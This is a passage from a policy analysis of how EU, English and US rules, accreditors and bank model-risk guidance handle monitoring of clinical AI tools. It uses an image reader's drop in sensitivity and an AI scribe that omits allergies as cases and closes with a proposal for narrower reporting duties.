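Under the AI Act, EU hospitals will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how a high-risk tool operates, and assign oversight to people with the right training and authority. A hospital that has reason to think the tool is dangerous must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. Hospitals must also keep any logs they control for at least six months, whereas ASTM advises keeping access logs for ten years.

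DCB0160, the companion to the suppliers' standard, already requires each English NHS organisation to assess the risks of using the product locally, with its own safety officer, hazard log and safety case. One hazard of the image reader would be that it misses a bleed and the scan waits in the queue. The controls might be a maximum waiting time for unflagged scans and a monthly review of missed cases. If the hospital later decides to leave some scans unread, the maximum waiting time no longer works as a control, and the safety officer has to reopen the safety case.

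The standard makes someone responsible, but it sets no error rate or sample size. A hospital could have a well-kept hazard log and still have no reference labels to check the model's outputs against.

### Clinicians

None of these rules requires individual doctors or nurses to monitor a model's performance. Clinicians remain responsible for their own decisions, and a court may ask whether a reasonable doctor would have followed the model's output.

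US law nevertheless places much of the burden of catching errors on professionals. Decision-support software can be exempt from the device rules partly because it is intended to let a professional review the basis for its recommendations. This criterion does not require evidence that professionals do so or that they notice mistakes. The exemption therefore depends on a safeguard that can fail often, as the mammography study showed.

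### Certification and accreditation

The Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, launched a voluntary certification for the responsible use of AI in June 2026. It covers governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring and validation of safety, and transparency and training (Garewal, 2026, *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold*). Hospitals seeking it must show, for instance, that they train staff on the tools in use.

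URAC, another US accreditor, has a programme that examines how organisations govern AI in their workflows and decisions. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes going through it and calls it healthcare's first AI accreditation. Garewal describes the Joint Commission's certification as the first of its kind for US healthcare organisations. Since both programmes are called the first, a hospital should read what each covers before relying on either label.

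There seems to be no published evidence yet that either programme reduces errors or harm, and the Joint Commission's is only six months old. Even if certified hospitals have fewer AI errors, certification might not be the reason, because hospitals that already monitor well are the most likely to apply. A better test would count missed cases at the same hospitals before and after certification, and compare the change with that at similar hospitals still waiting for inspection. For now, a certificate shows that inspectors accepted a hospital's arrangements, and a buyer or patient cannot infer from it that a particular tool is accurate.

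### What banks have done since 2011

US banks have had more detailed expectations for longer. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, two of the main bank supervisors, issued joint guidance on models used for tasks such as deciding who gets a loan. Under it, a bank kept an inventory of its models and had people who had not built a model, and did not profit from its use, validate it. Validation had three parts:

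- Check that the model's theory, data and assumptions are sound.
- Monitor it in use, including whether the software runs correctly and whether its results match those of alternative models.
- Compare its predictions with what actually happened.

The guidance also covered models that banks bought from vendors. Banks had to validate these models even if the vendor kept the formula secret.

Supervisors replaced the 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new version still covers validation and monitoring but excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are changing so quickly. Banks still have a general duty to control the risks of these tools. The guidance therefore sets expectations for a model that produces credit scores but not for a chatbot that answers customers' questions about the same loan. Hospitals have a similar gap in expectations for AI scribes.

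Banking guidance is not law, but supervisors examine banks regularly and can press them to correct weaknesses. No US agency does the same for a hospital's AI. Banks can also check their models' predictions more easily than hospitals can, because they record whether each borrower repays or defaults. However, they never learn whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid.

It is hard to tell how much the guidance improved banks' models, because no comparable group of banks went without it. The most useful practice for a hospital to copy is independent review, in which the team that chose a tool is not the only one to judge it. A hospital that already has a data scientist could arrange this at little cost.

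### One image reader and one scribe

Two failures show gaps in the rules. In the first, as in the earlier example, a scanner upgrade lowers the image reader's sensitivity on one machine from 90% to 60%. In the second, a vendor replaces the language model behind an AI scribe, and the notes start omitting allergies.

| | Image reader | AI scribe |
|---|---|---|
| US | A device. The manufacturer must report serious harm it learns of, but nobody has to measure sensitivity. | Probably not a device. No federal duty to monitor accuracy. |
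| EU | The manufacturer must collect performance data now. Hospitals must monitor from August 2028, unless the grace period applies. | If it only documents, at most transparency duties. If it gives clinical advice about a patient, device law applies. |
| England | Surveillance by the manufacturer and a safety case at the hospital. | NHS safety standards apply. A scribe that summarises is probably also a device. |

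In the US, the image reader's manufacturer may never learn about the 15 extra misses a month, because it does not see the patients' outcomes. The hospital has the outcomes but is not required to compare them with the image reader's flags. Reporting is required only after someone connects a miss with a death or serious injury, and radiologists may correct most misses before that happens. In the EU, the manufacturer must look for such problems, but until 2028 the AI Act does not require the hospital to help.

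The scribe can escape these requirements more easily. Innolitics reads the FDA's paper as suggesting that documentation tools may not be devices, and the 31 facts concern predictive tools, so they would not be required for a scribe that only drafts notes. Yet a scribe's error can harm a patient just as a wrong recommendation can, for example if the note omits a penicillin allergy and the doctor prescribes the drug. *Governing medical AI* notes that the same language model can face light rules when it does administrative work and device rules when it gives advice about a patient. A vendor could move a scribe from the first use to the second with an update, for example by adding suggested diagnoses at the end of each note.

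England's written rules have the fewest gaps. NHS England considers a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise consultations likely to be a medical device, and the safety standards apply to the vendor and the hospital whether or not it is one. But if the vendor places its scribe in the lowest-risk class of device, no outside body checks it before sale. The hospital would still discover that allergies were missing from the notes only if somebody compared the notes with recordings of the consultations.

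### Should the duties be stricter?

The first argument for stricter duties is that hospitals and vendors have weak incentives to find and report problems. A hospital pays the full cost of discovering that a tool's performance has declined, but every other hospital using the tool shares the benefit, so each will tend to monitor too little. A vendor may lose sales by publishing bad results. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) identifies weak surveillance after release as one of four main gaps in US rules, along with poor protection of disadvantaged groups, unclear accountability and unequal capacity among hospitals. The review covers only 22 studies, but readers can easily confirm from the rules themselves that authority is split among several agencies.

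A pilot in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, is a small example of what compulsory checking can find. In six states, AI tools help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the government sent compliance demands to four of the six vendors within three months. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share approved rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because a campaign group sued for the records, so compulsory checks are more useful when the results must also be published.

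Opponents can point to the cost and to rules that produced little except paperwork. ONC said it ended the disclosure rule partly because clinicians rarely opened the information. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports the government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings. That figure covers the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification criteria, many of them for outdated technology, so it is not an estimate of what AI disclosure cost.

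A stronger objection is that a law requiring every hospital to measure sensitivity each month would burden small hospitals. One with ten positive cases a month would spend scarce staff time on figures too imprecise to use. It might stop using a helpful tool instead, and its patients would wait longer for their scans to be read. Requiring monitoring before good methods exist can also entrench bad ones. For instance, a legal requirement to have an LLM judge score every scribe note would produce a lot of reassuring data but miss most omissions.

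These objections count more against broad, uniform duties than against narrow ones. A reasonable rule would require manufacturers of high-risk tools to announce every update and to publish, at least once a year, the rate of each tool's most dangerous error across a sample of hospitals. Hospitals in the sample would be paid to supply the outcomes. Small hospitals outside the sample would only have to check that the tool runs and report the misses they find. The same rule should cover AI scribes, because an allergy missing from a note can injure a patient whether or not the software is legally a device.
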